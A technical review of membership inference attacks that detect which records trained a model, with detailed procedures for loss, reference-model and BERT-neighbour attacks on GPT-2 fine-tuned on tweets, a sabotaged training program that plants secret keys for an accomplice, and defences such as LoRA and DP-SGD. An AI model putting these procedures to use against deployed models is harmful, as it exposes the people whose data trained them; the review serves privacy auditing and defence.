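The attack does not require a limit on the loss. The threshold worked on the image classifiers in the table, which used the same kind of unbounded loss. Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023), in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, point out that earlier results based on the gap depend on assumptions about the loss. They prove that in a broad class of regression problems, where a model predicts a number, loss-based attacks can be almost perfect once training has made the loss on the training data small enough.

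### Leakage without overfitting

A model can reveal which records it was trained on without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues demonstrated this with a training program that shares three secret keys with an attacker. For each training record and each key, the program generates an extra record with a scrambled input and a scrambled label, and it trains the model on these as well. To test a record, the attacker scrambles its input with each key and queries the model. If the model returns the expected label for all three keys, the record was in the training data.

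The trick lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by only 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points, so people without the keys would notice little. In large enough networks, the accomplice's advantage was at least 0.9 on all three image datasets, even on MNIST, where the gap in accuracy was under 2 points. This proves that leakage does not require overfitting, but only in the case where a developer uses sabotaged software.

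Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, trained their models without tampering. Accuracy on training data exceeded accuracy on new data by at most about one percentage point. Their attack targets the few records most likely to stand out.

The attacker trains shadow models on other data and uses their internal outputs to find records with few similar neighbours. The attacker then tests these records much as in the offline version of LiRA. A record is flagged as training data if the target model's loss on it is improbably low for a model that never trained on it.

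In the MNIST experiment, 16 of 20,000 images met the selection criteria. Long and colleagues trained 100 target models, and each image was in the training data of 50. The attack detected 591 of the 800 cases in which a selected image was a member, or 74%. It also raised 42 false alarms in the 800 cases in which the image was absent, so 93% of its positive predictions were correct. With a stricter threshold, it detected 195 of the member cases and raised no false alarms.

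Results on other data were much weaker. For five selected patients in a breast cancer dataset, the attack found 8 of 250 cases with one false alarm. For 13 people in a census dataset, it found 34 of 650 with 12 false alarms. Even on MNIST, the selection method picked fewer than one in a thousand images, although Long and colleagues acknowledge that it misses some vulnerable records.

The accuracy gap also did not reflect how exposed the images were during training. After 1,000 epochs, the MNIST models had 97% accuracy on training images and 96% on new ones, and the attack detected 6% of the cases it targeted. After 10,000 epochs, the accuracies were 99% and 98%, the same gap, but the attack detected 74%. The two tests used different selections of images, which may explain part of the increase.

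L2 regularisation reduced the risk for most images but did not reliably remove it. Under looser selection rules, 52 images qualified without regularisation and only one qualified with a mild penalty. The attack still detected that image in 55% of the models trained on it. With a penalty ten times as strong, the detection rate for the one remaining image was 4% according to the paper's detailed results but 34% according to its introduction.

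An attacker may not need to query a record to tell whether a model was trained on it. For one person in the census dataset, querying the person's own record identified none of the models trained on it. Combining the models' answers to queries on 15 artificial records, chosen because the person's data influenced those answers, identified 14% of those models with no false positives. Refusing to answer queries about a particular record would therefore not fully protect it.

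### Why rare records stay exposed

Thousands of people tweet "good morning", and removing one such tweet from the training data changes almost nothing, because the model learns the same thing from the others. If a tweet is unlike any other, the model can learn what is in it only if that tweet is in the training data. Long and colleagues call this effect a *unique influence*.

Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, calculated the effect for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. They define a gap for each record, namely its expected loss if the model did not train on it minus its expected loss if the model did. When there are many more records than features, this gap is approximately

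2 × *h* × *e*² / (*n* − *p*)

Here *n* is the number of training records and *p* the number of features. The leverage, *h*, measures how unusual the record's features are. The error, *e*, is the distance between the record's actual value and a perfect model's prediction.

Suppose there are 1,010 records with 10 features each. An ordinary record might have *h* = 10 and *e* = 1, which gives a gap of 0.02. An unusual one with *h* = 50 and *e* = 3 has a gap of about 0.9, 45 times as large. But one such record raises the average gap only from 0.020 to 0.021, so a developer who monitored the average would not notice it.

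A record's exposure depends on how unusual it is multiplied by how hard its label is to predict, so an unusual record with an easily predicted label is not much exposed. In a tweet classifier, the most exposed training tweet would probably have rare vocabulary and a label that the vocabulary does not suggest. Dorseuil and colleagues extended their measure to deep networks by applying it to the last layer. The extended measure needs only one trained model and identified the records most vulnerable to attacks such as LiRA better than the training loss did.

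Long and colleagues suggest that developers find such records and drop the ones that contribute little to accuracy. Dorseuil and colleagues object that deletion often exposes other records. When the most unusual post is removed, another becomes the most unusual, which earlier research named the "privacy onion effect".

*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) studied seven medical datasets and found that attacks could succeed almost perfectly against some patients, even when overall success was close to guessing and the developers had taken steps against overfitting.

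### Memorisation during fine-tuning

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) identifies fine-tuning as the high-risk setting for language models because it makes repeated passes over small datasets. In *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (2022), Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for 20 epochs on Wikipedia articles, on the Penn Treebank (mostly newspaper text) and on emails from the energy company Enron. After each epoch, they attacked the model by comparing each text's probability under the fine-tuned model with its probability under the original GPT-2. They set the threshold so that the false positive rate was at most 10%.

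Training went through three phases. In the first, the model improved on unseen text while the attack's TPR rose. In the second, perplexity on unseen text levelled off and the generalisation gap barely changed, but the TPR kept climbing. Perplexity on unseen text got worse only in the third phase, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Earlier research on BERT classifiers had suggested that developers could stop anywhere in the second phase, since the model's performance was stable. Mireshghallah and colleagues advise stopping early in that phase, because further epochs increase memorisation without usefully improving accuracy.

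Over training as a whole, models with wider gaps still had higher TPRs. But the gap predicted TPR poorly in the middle phase, when a careful developer is likely to stop training.

Leakage also depended on which parameters were trained. The table gives results for Wikipedia at points where the models had broadly similar perplexities. Adapters are small modules added to a model whose original weights stay frozen.

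| Part of GPT-2 trained | Parameters trained (millions) | Perplexity on unseen text | Attack TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer ("head") only | 38.6 | 23.9 | 81.6% |
| Whole model | 124.4 | 23.1 | 19.2% |
| One of the 12 blocks | 7.1 | 23.4–24.4 | 20.8–22.6% |
| Larger adapters | 7.1 | 23.6 | 16.8% |
| Smaller adapters | 0.9 | 21.8 | 15.2% |

Training only the head leaked far more than training the whole model, which has three times as many parameters. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that the head's position matters as well as its size, because the head directly produces the next-token predictions. On the Penn Treebank and the emails, the head-only models also had wider generalisation gaps, so ordinary overfitting may explain part of the difference.

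A second measure partly changed the ranking. The team planted 50 copies of a canary, "the secret number is 940955", in the training data and measured its exposure, where a score of about 20 means an attacker can reliably extract the number. On the emails, exposure was 10.8 when fine-tuning the head, 1.4 when fine-tuning the whole model, and 14.5 when fine-tuning the larger adapters. Training a small share of the parameters is therefore not safe in itself. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) adds that the membership attack misses many members, so a low TPR may understate how much a model has memorised, a limitation that Mireshghallah and colleagues also acknowledge.

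### How much more data helps

A larger fine-tuning set reduces each record's influence on the model. In *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects membership inference. They fine-tuned image classifiers, mainly by training a new last layer on a large pre-trained model, and attacked them using LiRA with 256 shadow models. At a fixed FPR, the membership advantage was roughly proportional to 1/√S, where S is the number of training examples with the same label, so quadrupling S roughly halved the advantage.

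They derived this rate from a simplified classifier that compares each record with the average of its class. Adding one record to a class of S records moves the average by about 1/S. Random variation in which other records are selected moves it by about 1/√S. The attacker has to detect the smaller movement against the larger one, and their ratio is 1/√S.

Extra data protected the most exposed record much less than the average one. In a set of tissue images with two labels, the attacker's advantage on the most exposed record fell in proportion to S^−0.27, where S is the number of examples per label, so halving it would take about 13 times as many examples. Tobaben and colleagues extrapolated how much data would bring the TPR at a 10% FPR down to about 27%, the most that differential privacy with ε = 1 allows. The average record would need 160 examples per label, and the most exposed record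 about 7 million.

These figures are for images, and an attacker who already knows some of the other training records may do better than the power law predicts. The high leakage from GPT-2's head also may not apply to a two-label classifier, whose last layer has a few thousand parameters rather than 38.6 million. If the pattern in images holds for tweets, the most exposed tweets will tend to have the rarest labels, and collecting more tweets with common labels will do little to protect them.

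Overfitting is sufficient for some leakage but not necessary. If the loss has an upper limit B and the average loss is higher on non-members than on members, at least one attack has an advantage of gap/B, where the gap is the difference between the two averages. This advantage may be small. A gap of zero doesn't rule out leakage, because members and non-members can have the same average loss and still be easy to tell apart. If every member had a loss of 1.0 and the non-members were split evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the gap would be zero, but an attacker who knew the pattern could classify every example correctly.

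## GPT-2 fine-tuned on tweets

The loss-threshold attack needs only one query per text, so it is the obvious first attack to try on a generator fine-tuned on social media posts. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) tried it on tweets, along with two attacks that correct for how predictable each tweet is. They fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 150,000 tweets from Sentiment140, a public collection from 2009, and held out another 150,000 as non-members. For comparison, they fine-tuned separate copies on 60,000 summaries of news articles and 100,000 excerpts from Wikipedia, with equal numbers held out. Their attacker can obtain the loss on any text but cannot see the model's weights.

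Fine-tuning made GPT-2 better at predicting tweets in general. Its perplexity on tweets outside the training set fell from 200.3 to 84.7, which means its average loss fell by about 0.86, from about 5.30 to 4.44. A drop in loss is therefore not evidence of membership by itself.

### Why raw loss misleads on short posts

A tweet's loss usually depends far more on its wording than on whether the model was trained on it, so a stock phrase such as "happy birthday to my best friend" can look like a member when it is not. The problem is worse for short posts, where a single rare name or misspelling can make a member look like a non-member. Lowering one token's probability from 0.1 to 0.0001 raises the average loss by about 1 in a seven-token tweet, but by only 0.02 in a 295-token post.

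The other two attacks estimate what each tweet's loss would be without training. Unlike the full LiRA attack, they do not account for training lowering the loss more on some tweets than on others.

### Three ways to score a tweet

Write L(*x*) for the fine-tuned model's loss on a tweet *x*, and L_ref(*x*) for a reference model's loss on the same tweet. The three scores are:

- Loss: L(*x*)
- Reference: L(*x*) − L_ref(*x*)
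- Neighbours: L(*x*) − [L(*x*₁) + L(*x*₂) + … + L(*x*₁₀₀)] / 100

The neighbours, *x*₁ to *x*₁₀₀, are copies of the tweet, each with one word changed. In all three attacks, a lower score suggests membership, and the attacker sets a separate threshold for each attack.

Suppose the tweet "my boss just cried in the lift" is in the training set and each word is one token. The fine-tuned model's loss on the tweet is 3.9, and base GPT-2's is 5.6. The fine-tuned model's average loss on the 100 neighbours is 4.4. These numbers and the thresholds in the table are invented.

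| Attack | Score | Threshold for a 1% FPR | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.9 | 2.2 | Non-member |
| Reference (base GPT-2) | 3.9 − 5.6 = −1.7 | −1.6 | Member |
| Neighbours | 3.9 − 4.4 = −0.5 | −0.4 | Member |

The loss attack misses the tweet because many unseen tweets have losses below 3.9. The reference attack catches it because fine-tuning lowered its loss by 1.7, about twice the average drop on unseen tweets. The neighbour attack also catches it because its loss is 0.5 per token lower than a typical neighbour's. Over seven tokens, that difference adds up to 3.5, so the fine-tuned model gives the original wording about 33 times the probability of a typical neighbour.

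One neighbour of "my boss just cried in the lift" might be "my boss just cried in the car". GPT-2 predicts from left to right, so the words before the replacement have the same loss in both versions, and any difference comes from the last word. People write about cars far more often than lifts, so if the model gives "lift" the higher probability, training on this tweet is a likely explanation.

### How BERT produces the neighbours

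A neighbour has to sound as natural as the original, or its loss will be higher for reasons unrelated to membership. Paraphrasing tools can change a sentence's structure, so Mattern and colleagues instead replaced single words using BERT, which predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. The procedure has three steps.

1. For each word, the attacker keeps the word in place but randomly blanks out about 70% of the numbers that represent it inside BERT. This leaves BERT with a hint of the meaning. With the word completely hidden, BERT might replace "cried" with "smiled".
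2. BERT returns a probability for every possible word in that position. The attacker divides each substitute's probability by one minus the original word's probability. If BERT gives "boss" 0.90 and "manager" 0.04, then "manager" scores 0.04/0.10 = 0.4. Without this division, a word that BERT recognised easily would seem to have no good substitutes.
3. The attacker ranks the substitutions for all positions together and keeps the best 100.

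This method is harder to apply to short tweets because a seven-word tweet needs an average of 14 substitutes per word, and few words have that many good ones. The attack also assumes that the neighbours are non-members. That is probably true of the lift tweet's neighbours, but "good morning everyone" and "good morning world" could easily both be in a set of 150,000 tweets.

### Results on the tweets

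Mattern and colleagues tested four reference models. The first was base GPT-2, which requires no extra data or training. They fine-tuned the second on 20,000 tweets from a dataset about depression and the third on 25,000 tweets from a dataset of offensive language, both of which an attacker could realistically find. They fine-tuned the fourth on another 150,000 tweets from Sentiment140 to represent an attacker with ideal data.

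| Attack | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.60 | 2.08% | 0.11% | 0.02% |
| Reference: base GPT-2 | 0.75 | 5.66% | 0.98% | 0.22% |
| Reference: depression tweets | 0.81 | 6.49% | 1.10% | 0.24% |
| Reference: offensive-language tweets | 0.77 | 6.61% | 1.19% | 0.25% |
| 100 neighbours | 0.77 | 7.35% | 1.43% | 0.28% |
| Reference: other Sentiment140 tweets | 0.89 | 13.90% | 1.59% | 0.28% |

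At an FPR of 1%, the neighbour attack would identify about 11,000 of the 150,000 members and wrongly flag 1,500 non-members. At the same FPR, the loss attack would identify about 3,100. At an FPR of 0.1%, the loss attack was barely better than guessing.

Mattern and colleagues conclude that their neighbour attack consistently outperforms reference-based attacks when the attacker has realistic data. On the tweets, this is true at low FPRs but not for AUC, where the reference model trained on depression tweets did better (0.81 against 0.77) and the one trained on offensive tweets tied. Low FPRs matter more to an attacker who wants to identify individual members, so the conclusion is defensible if limited to low FPRs.

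The neighbour attack's lead at low FPRs was also smaller on tweets than on the other texts. At an FPR of 1%, the neighbour attack identified 7.35% of member tweets and the best realistic reference attack identified 6.61%. The figures were 8.29% and 4.91% on news, and 2.32% and 1.21% on Wikipedia, where base GPT-2 was the only realistic reference model.

The comparison somewhat favored the reference models that needed training, because the team kept the version of each one with which the attack worked best. A real attacker could not make that choice without already knowing some of the members.

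The attack using the ideal reference model identified nearly twice as many members as the neighbour attack at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, but no more at an FPR of 0.01%. The lower rate allows only 15 false positives among 150,000 non-members, so a few unusual tweets could have changed either attack's result there.

In this experiment, every attack identified a larger share of member tweets than of member Wikipedia excerpts at a false positive rate of 1%, even though the tweets were shorter. The training sets also differed in size, and the models may have overfitted them to different degrees, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

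Mattern and colleagues call all their reference-based attacks LiRA, and several later papers do the same. The name can mislead because each of these attacks uses a single reference model, while the original LiRA attack by Carlini and colleagues uses many shadow models. The results in the table are therefore weak evidence of how many training tweets the full LiRA attack would identify.

### How good the reference model has to be

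The two realistic sets of tweets were much smaller than the target's training set and differed from it in subject. The news experiment suggests that their small size is at most part of the reason those reference models did worse than the ideal one. In that experiment, the realistic reference models had 60,000 training texts each, as many as the target, and still caught fewer than 5% of members at an FPR of 1%, compared with 18.9% for the ideal reference model.

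A poor reference model cannot separate the effect of training on a particular tweet from the effect of training on tweets in general. Fine-tuning makes hashtags and usernames much more predictable, even in tweets outside the training set. A tweet full of them can therefore have a very low reference score without being a member, unless the reference model has learned the same patterns.

Mattern and colleagues ran the attack with versions of a reference model saved at several points during its training on ideal data. The attack worked best when the reference model's perplexity on unseen tweets was close to the target model's, which was 84.7. It outperformed the neighbour attack only when the two perplexities were almost equal. An attacker who can measure the target's perplexity on fresh tweets could use it to decide when to stop training the reference model, but would still need suitable tweets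 to train it on.

### How many neighbours, and how close

More neighbours made the attack stronger on tweets, although the gains became smaller.

| Neighbours | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.93% | 0.57% |
| 10 | 4.88% | 0.62% |
| 25 | 6.21% | 1.01% |
| 50 | 6.63% | 1.34% |
| 100 | 7.35% | 1.43% |

With only five neighbours, the neighbourhood attack nearly doubled the loss attack's TPR of 2.08% at an FPR of 1%. It needed 25 neighbours to beat the comparison with base GPT-2, which takes one extra query to a public model.

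Changing more words per neighbour weakened the attack. At an FPR of 1%, the TPR fell from 7.35% with one replacement to 4.86% with two and 4.37% with three. More replacements could have helped, because a neighbour with only one new word keeps most of a memorised tweet intact. The model may therefore give it a low loss too, which shrinks the difference the attack relies on.

Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, describe the same trade-off for images. A distant neighbour poorly predicts the score the original would have without training, while training on the original also affects the score of a very close neighbour. When they used an image generator to make variations of a member image, slight variations scored much like members, and stronger ones better approximated non-members. They found no rule for choosing the right distance in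 advance, since it depends on the image and the model. For tweets, the results favour close neighbours, probably because each extra substitution makes the sentence less natural.

Rita and colleagues also fit a normal distribution to the neighbours' scores and measure how far the original lies in its tail, as in offline LiRA, rather than subtracting only the neighbours' average. On CIFAR-10, their best version identified 85% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 97% for offline LiRA. However, they had deliberately mislabelled the tested images to encourage memorisation, and their best version needs a copy of the target model saved early in training, which an outsider would rarely have. They have not tested the method on language models.

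Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, offer a theoretical reason why comparing neighbours should work. They argue that memorisation makes a training text more probable than the texts around it. If probability were height on a map, a member would stand near a peak. To test for a peak, one can take a small step *h* in some direction *z*, take an equal step the opposite way, and calculate

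[*p*(*x* + *hz*) + *p*(*x* − *hz*) − 2*p*(*x*)] / *h*²

On an even slope with heights of 8, 10 and 12, the numerator is 8 + 12 − 20 = 0. At a peak with heights of 8, 10 and 8, it is 8 + 8 − 20 = −4. The calculation therefore distinguishes a text that is more probable than all nearby texts from one that is merely in a probable region. The neighbour attack only approximates this test because BERT's substitutions do not come in opposite pairs.

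A text can also be much more probable than slightly altered versions of it for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. Replacing a word in a famous song lyric makes it much less probable under almost any language model, because the base model's training data probably contained the lyric many times. A tweet quoting the lyric could therefore look like a member even if it was not in the fine-tuning set.

### The test with differential privacy

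Mattern and colleagues also tested the neighbour attack against GPT-2 models trained with DP-SGD, the standard training method for differential privacy. They ran this test on the news summaries, where the attack had worked best, but not on tweets.

| Training | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 8.29% | 1.73% | 0.29% |
| ε = 10 | 1.52% | 0.13% | 0.01% |
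| ε = 5 | 1.29% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The attack performed close to guessing on both private models. But the privacy guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. At an FPR of 1%, differential privacy with ε = 5 permits a TPR of more than 99%, so a better attack might still succeed. Mattern and colleagues also do not report how much the noise worsened the models' predictions.

In *DF-MIA*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed how much the choice of attack can matter. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo on news with DP-SGD at ε = 30, a weaker guarantee. At an FPR of 1%, the neighbour attack had a TPR of 1.2%, so an auditor who ran only that attack would have concluded that almost nothing leaked. Their own attack, which fine-tunes a reference model on the texts under test, had a TPR of 4.8% at the same FPR.

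### Tests on newer models

Three teams have re-run the neighbour attack on larger fine-tuned models. Fu and colleagues used GPT-2, GPT-J, Falcon-7B and LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned with LoRA on Wikipedia articles and two news datasets. Huang and colleagues used GPT-Neo-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and LLaMA-3-8B on the same kinds of text. *LoRA-Leak* used Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on news, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions. The table gives each team's range of AUCs alongside the original tweet results.

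| Test | Loss alone | Neighbours | Base model as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattern and colleagues, tweets | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Fu and colleagues | 0.53–0.63 | 0.55–0.65 | 0.63–0.78 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.59–0.74 | 0.60–0.77 | 0.66–0.85 |
| *LoRA-Leak*, Llama-2 | 0.53–0.65 | 0.50–0.61 | 0.58–0.71 |

The neighbour attack was usually weaker in these tests than on the tweets, and comparing against the base model usually worked better. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, an attack that used the base model as the reference outperformed the neighbour attack for all 12 combinations of model and dataset. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified 8.0% to 13.5% of members, compared with 2.4% to 4.1% for the neighbour attack.

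Huang and colleagues found more mixed results. The base-model comparison had the higher AUC in seven of nine cases, but the neighbour attack had the higher TPR at an FPR of 1% in six. In the tweet experiment, too, a reference attack had a better AUC but a worse TPR at low FPRs.

On Llama-2, the neighbour attack did worse than the plain loss attack on all three datasets, and on the chatbot conversations it was no better than guessing. *LoRA-Leak* suggests that specialised fine-tuning data is hard to paraphrase convincingly. Slang and misspellings may also make tweets hard for BERT to paraphrase, which would help explain why the neighbour attack's lead over the reference attacks was smaller on tweets than on news.

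The short length of tweets may also weaken the attack. Huang and colleagues found that it became stronger as they lengthened the texts from 32 to 256 tokens. In 2009, tweets could be at most 140 characters long, or roughly 30 to 40 tokens, so even the longest tweets in Sentiment140 would be near the bottom of that range, where the attack was weakest. None of the three teams tested tweets, so it is unclear which method would do better on a newer model fine-tuned on them.

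An attacker can also combine the two methods to deal with the song lyric problem. The attacker calculates the neighbour score under both the fine-tuned model and the base model, then subtracts one from the other. If the base model already gave the lyric a higher probability than its neighbours, the subtraction cancels that out and leaves only the change from fine-tuning. This raised the neighbour attack's AUC on Llama-2 from 0.613 to 0.718 on news, from 0.500 to 0.646 on conversations and from 0.551 to 0.646 on medical questions. The combination also beat comparing the two models' losses on all three datasets.

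Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) estimate in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* that the neighbour attack needs about 101 runs of the target model per text, one for the original and one for each neighbour. Comparing the target with its base model takes two runs. This comparison remains useful on newer models. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* that it raised the AUC on one set of synthetic lessons from 0.57 to 0.70. The neighbour attack is most useful to an attacker who does not know which base model the developer started from, or cannot get token probabilities from it.

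## A hate-speech classifier fine-tuned on tweets

A classifier that sorts tweets into hateful and not hateful gives an attacker far less information than a text generator does. In *SoK: Reducing the Vulnerability of Fine-tuned Language Models to Membership Inference Attacks*, Amit, Goldsteen and Farkash (2024) measured how much such a classifier still reveals about its training tweets and tried several ways to reduce the leak.

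The researchers fine-tuned two base models on about 13,000 tweets, each labelled hateful or not. A classifier that always chose the more common label would be right on about 60% of these tweets. The base models were RoBERTa-base, a BERT-type model with 125 million parameters, and Flan-T5-base, which has 248 million parameters and writes its answers as text. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned both models on about 10,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative.

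### An attack by the model's owner

Amit and colleagues took the position of an organisation auditing its own model. The auditor has the training set, so it does not need shadow models. In each run, the auditor queries the target model with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, trains an attack model on the outputs, and tests it on another 1,000 of each. The team averaged the results of 20 runs, each with different random samples.

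An outsider is in a weaker position because shadow models only approximate the target, and an outsider with no known members cannot check which attack works best on the target. Amit and colleagues tried several types of attack model, such as neural networks and random forests, with different sets of input features, and kept the best combination in each run. Their results are therefore close to a worst case for attacks of this kind, though a different kind of attack could do better.

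Taking the highest AUC from many attacks can also give a value slightly above 0.5 when nothing leaks. The AUC was between 0.522 and 0.529 for all eight versions of Flan-T5 trained on film reviews, with or without differential privacy. A result in that range may mean no leakage.

The attack model could use six features:

- the target's loss on the tweet
- the modified entropy, which is low only if the target is both confident and correct (ordinary entropy ignores whether it is correct)
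- the correct label
- the label the target predicted
- the scaled logits, meaning how far each label's raw score falls below the highest one
- a likelihood ratio, which compares the loss with the average and spread of losses in the attack model's training data

For a two-label classifier like this RoBERTa model, all six can be calculated from the correct label and the target's confidence in it. The attack model can therefore learn a separate threshold for each label, but unlike LiRA, it cannot distinguish a tweet that the target memorised from one that is easy for any classifier to label. The likelihood ratio in this list uses LiRA's formula, but with the same averages for every tweet.

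### Epochs and batch size

The attack's AUC rose with the number of epochs, most steeply for RoBERTa on tweets. For RoBERTa on film reviews and Flan-T5 on tweets, it stopped rising after the sixth epoch, as did the loss on unseen texts.

Batch size also affected the AUC, which fell as the batches grew. The training program computes a gradient, or proposed change to the weights, for each example and averages the gradients in each batch before updating the model. With 10,000 tweets and ten epochs, batches of 16 produce 6,250 updates and batches of 256 produce about 400. Amit and colleagues tried batch sizes from 16 to 256, always with ten epochs. They adjusted the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to keep RoBERTa's accuracy on unseen tweets at about 79%.

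Their explanation is that an average over more tweets contains less information about any one of them, so the model learns what the tweets have in common. That is plausible, but larger batches also meant fewer updates and a different learning rate, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of averaging. The result is useful to developers whatever the cause, because leakage fell without a loss of accuracy.

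More training data also tended to lower the AUC for RoBERTa, but not for Flan-T5.

### Results for RoBERTa

The table shows the results for RoBERTa on tweets. Accuracy is the share of unseen tweets that the classifier labels correctly.

| Version | Attack AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no defence | 0.798 | 2.6% | 79.1% |
| Pruning | 0.671 | 1.4% | 69.3% |
| Distilled base model | 0.736 | 2.3% | 78.2% |
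| GAP pruning | 0.580 | 1.4% | 74.5% |
| LoRA | 0.582 | 1.5% | 79.8% |
| Distilled base model with LoRA | 0.602 | 1.4% | 79.3% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 2 | 0.543 | 1.3% | 72.4% |
| DP-SGD with LoRA, ε = 2 | 0.536 | 0.9% | 74.0% |

At an FPR of 1%, the attack on the undefended model identified only 2.6% of members, or about 26 of the 1,000 in each test, along with 10 false positives. Even an auditor with inside knowledge could confidently identify very few tweets as members, although the AUC of 0.798 suggests that the model is badly exposed.

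Much of the AUC probably comes from identifying non-members, as with the loss attack on CIFAR-10. Amit and colleagues note that models like RoBERTa often reach perfect accuracy on their training data within a few rounds of training. If this one did, any tweet it mislabels must be a non-member. It mislabels about 21% of unseen tweets, which is enough for an AUC of about 0.60 even if the attacker ignores the model's confidence. Lower confidence on other unseen tweets would raise the AUC further. Neither clue helps much in identifying members.

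The TPR at 1% FPR barely distinguishes the defences. All except the distilled model without LoRA have a TPR between 0.9% and 1.5%, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.4 to 0.8 points, so any ranking has to rely mostly on AUC.

### Pruning and distillation

Pruning deletes weights after training, in the hope of removing some of what the model memorised. The simplest version removes the weights closest to zero. Removing 30% of the weights, as shown in the table, lowered the AUC to 0.671 but also reduced accuracy by almost 10 points. The team tried removing between 10% and 90%. By the time a RoBERTa model's AUC fell below 0.60, its accuracy had dropped by more than 20%, so pruning is a poor defence.

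GAP pruning instead removes weights after each epoch of fine-tuning and adds a penalty for large differences between the model's outputs for the two labels. The penalty discourages the extreme confidence that the attack relies on. The AUC fell to 0.580 and accuracy fell by 4.6 points. Because the method combines pruning with a penalty, the result does not show how much each contributes.

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The team started from a public, distilled version of RoBERTa with six layers instead of twelve, then fine-tuned all of it on the tweets. Amit and colleagues write that this gave RoBERTa no protection, but their figures are mixed. Distillation helped somewhat on tweets, where the AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.736, but not on film reviews, where it rose from 0.630 to 0.673. A smaller base model is therefore not a dependable defence.

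### How LoRA works, and why it may limit memorisation

LoRA had the best combination of low AUC and high accuracy on the tweets. A typical layer of RoBERTa-base represents each token as 768 numbers and multiplies them by a 768 × 768 matrix of weights, *W*. Full fine-tuning can change all 589,824 weights in that matrix. LoRA leaves *W* frozen and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, so that the layer's output for an input *x* becomes

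*Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

In these experiments, *A* had 8 rows and *B* had 8 columns. *A* reduces the 768 numbers to 8, and *B* turns those 8 into a correction to the layer's original output. Together they contain 12,288 weights, about 2% as many as *W*. Across all of RoBERTa, LoRA trained about 1.5 million parameters instead of 125 million.

If two inputs give the same 8 numbers, they receive the same correction, however much they differ otherwise. Full fine-tuning could learn a correction for an odd misspelling that occurs in a single hateful tweet. LoRA has only 8 numbers to use, so training should favour patterns that recur in many tweets, such as common slurs. *PrivAuditor*, by Zhu, Chen and colleagues, traces LoRA to the hypothesis that adapting a model to a new task changes its weights in only a few independent directions. The tweet results fit that hypothesis, since LoRA was slightly more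 accurate than full fine-tuning.

Memorisation is still possible when fine-tuning trains only a small number of parameters. LoRA trained more than 100 parameters for every tweet in the collection, and in the GPT-2 experiments on emails, models trained with small adapters revealed a planted secret more readily than fully fine-tuned models did.

LoRA may also have leaked less partly because it fitted the training tweets less closely. Amit and colleagues do not compare LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same training loss. RoBERTa's AUC rose steeply with the number of epochs, so stopping full fine-tuning earlier might have given some of the same benefit. Chen and colleagues caution that LoRA's protection is less robust when the models compared must perform equally well. This concern applies less here because LoRA lost no accuracy on the tweets, and *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* also reports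 less memorisation with LoRA at strong task performance.

### The cost of differential privacy

DP-SGD, which caps each tweet's gradient and adds noise, reduced the attack's AUC to 0.543 at ε = 2. Applying it to LoRA's matrices alone gave 0.536, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Both results are close to the AUC this attack may reach when nothing leaks. The private models used batches of 250, compared with 128 for ordinary RoBERTa, so larger batches may explain part of the drop.

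On tweets, RoBERTa lost 6.7 points of accuracy with DP-SGD and 5.1 with DP-SGD and LoRA. Amit and colleagues report that these methods lower accuracy by up to 3%, which is right for RoBERTa on film reviews, where the loss was about 2 points. The 3% figure appears in a comparison of Flan-T5 models, but even there DP-SGD with LoRA lowered accuracy on tweets by 4.8 points. These losses are large for this task, because undefended RoBERTa is 19 points more accurate than always choosing the more common label, and DP-SGD removes about a third of that advantage.

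The paper concludes that differential privacy offers the best balance of privacy and accuracy. To decide how much to prune, the team averaged a model's accuracy with 100% minus its AUC. By that measure, LoRA alone and LoRA with differential privacy are nearly tied on the tweets, at 60.8% and 60.2%. On film reviews, the private version leads, 67.4% to 65.1%. The formula weights AUC and accuracy equally, which few developers would accept without considering who wrote the texts.

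Differential privacy reduces the classifier's accuracy, but it also limits attacks stronger than this one, including ones that nobody has invented yet. At an FPR of 1%, a guarantee of ε = 2 allows a TPR of up to about 7.4%. This attack reached only 2.6% against RoBERTa with no defence, so it was too weak to test the guarantee.

The same weakness affects another of the paper's findings. When the team raised ε to values at which the privacy guarantee is practically meaningless, the AUC rose only marginally. They suggest that a large ε can still be adequate in practice when a small one makes training too difficult. That may be true, but the attack cannot separate memorised tweets from easy ones, so the small rise in AUC is weak evidence for it.

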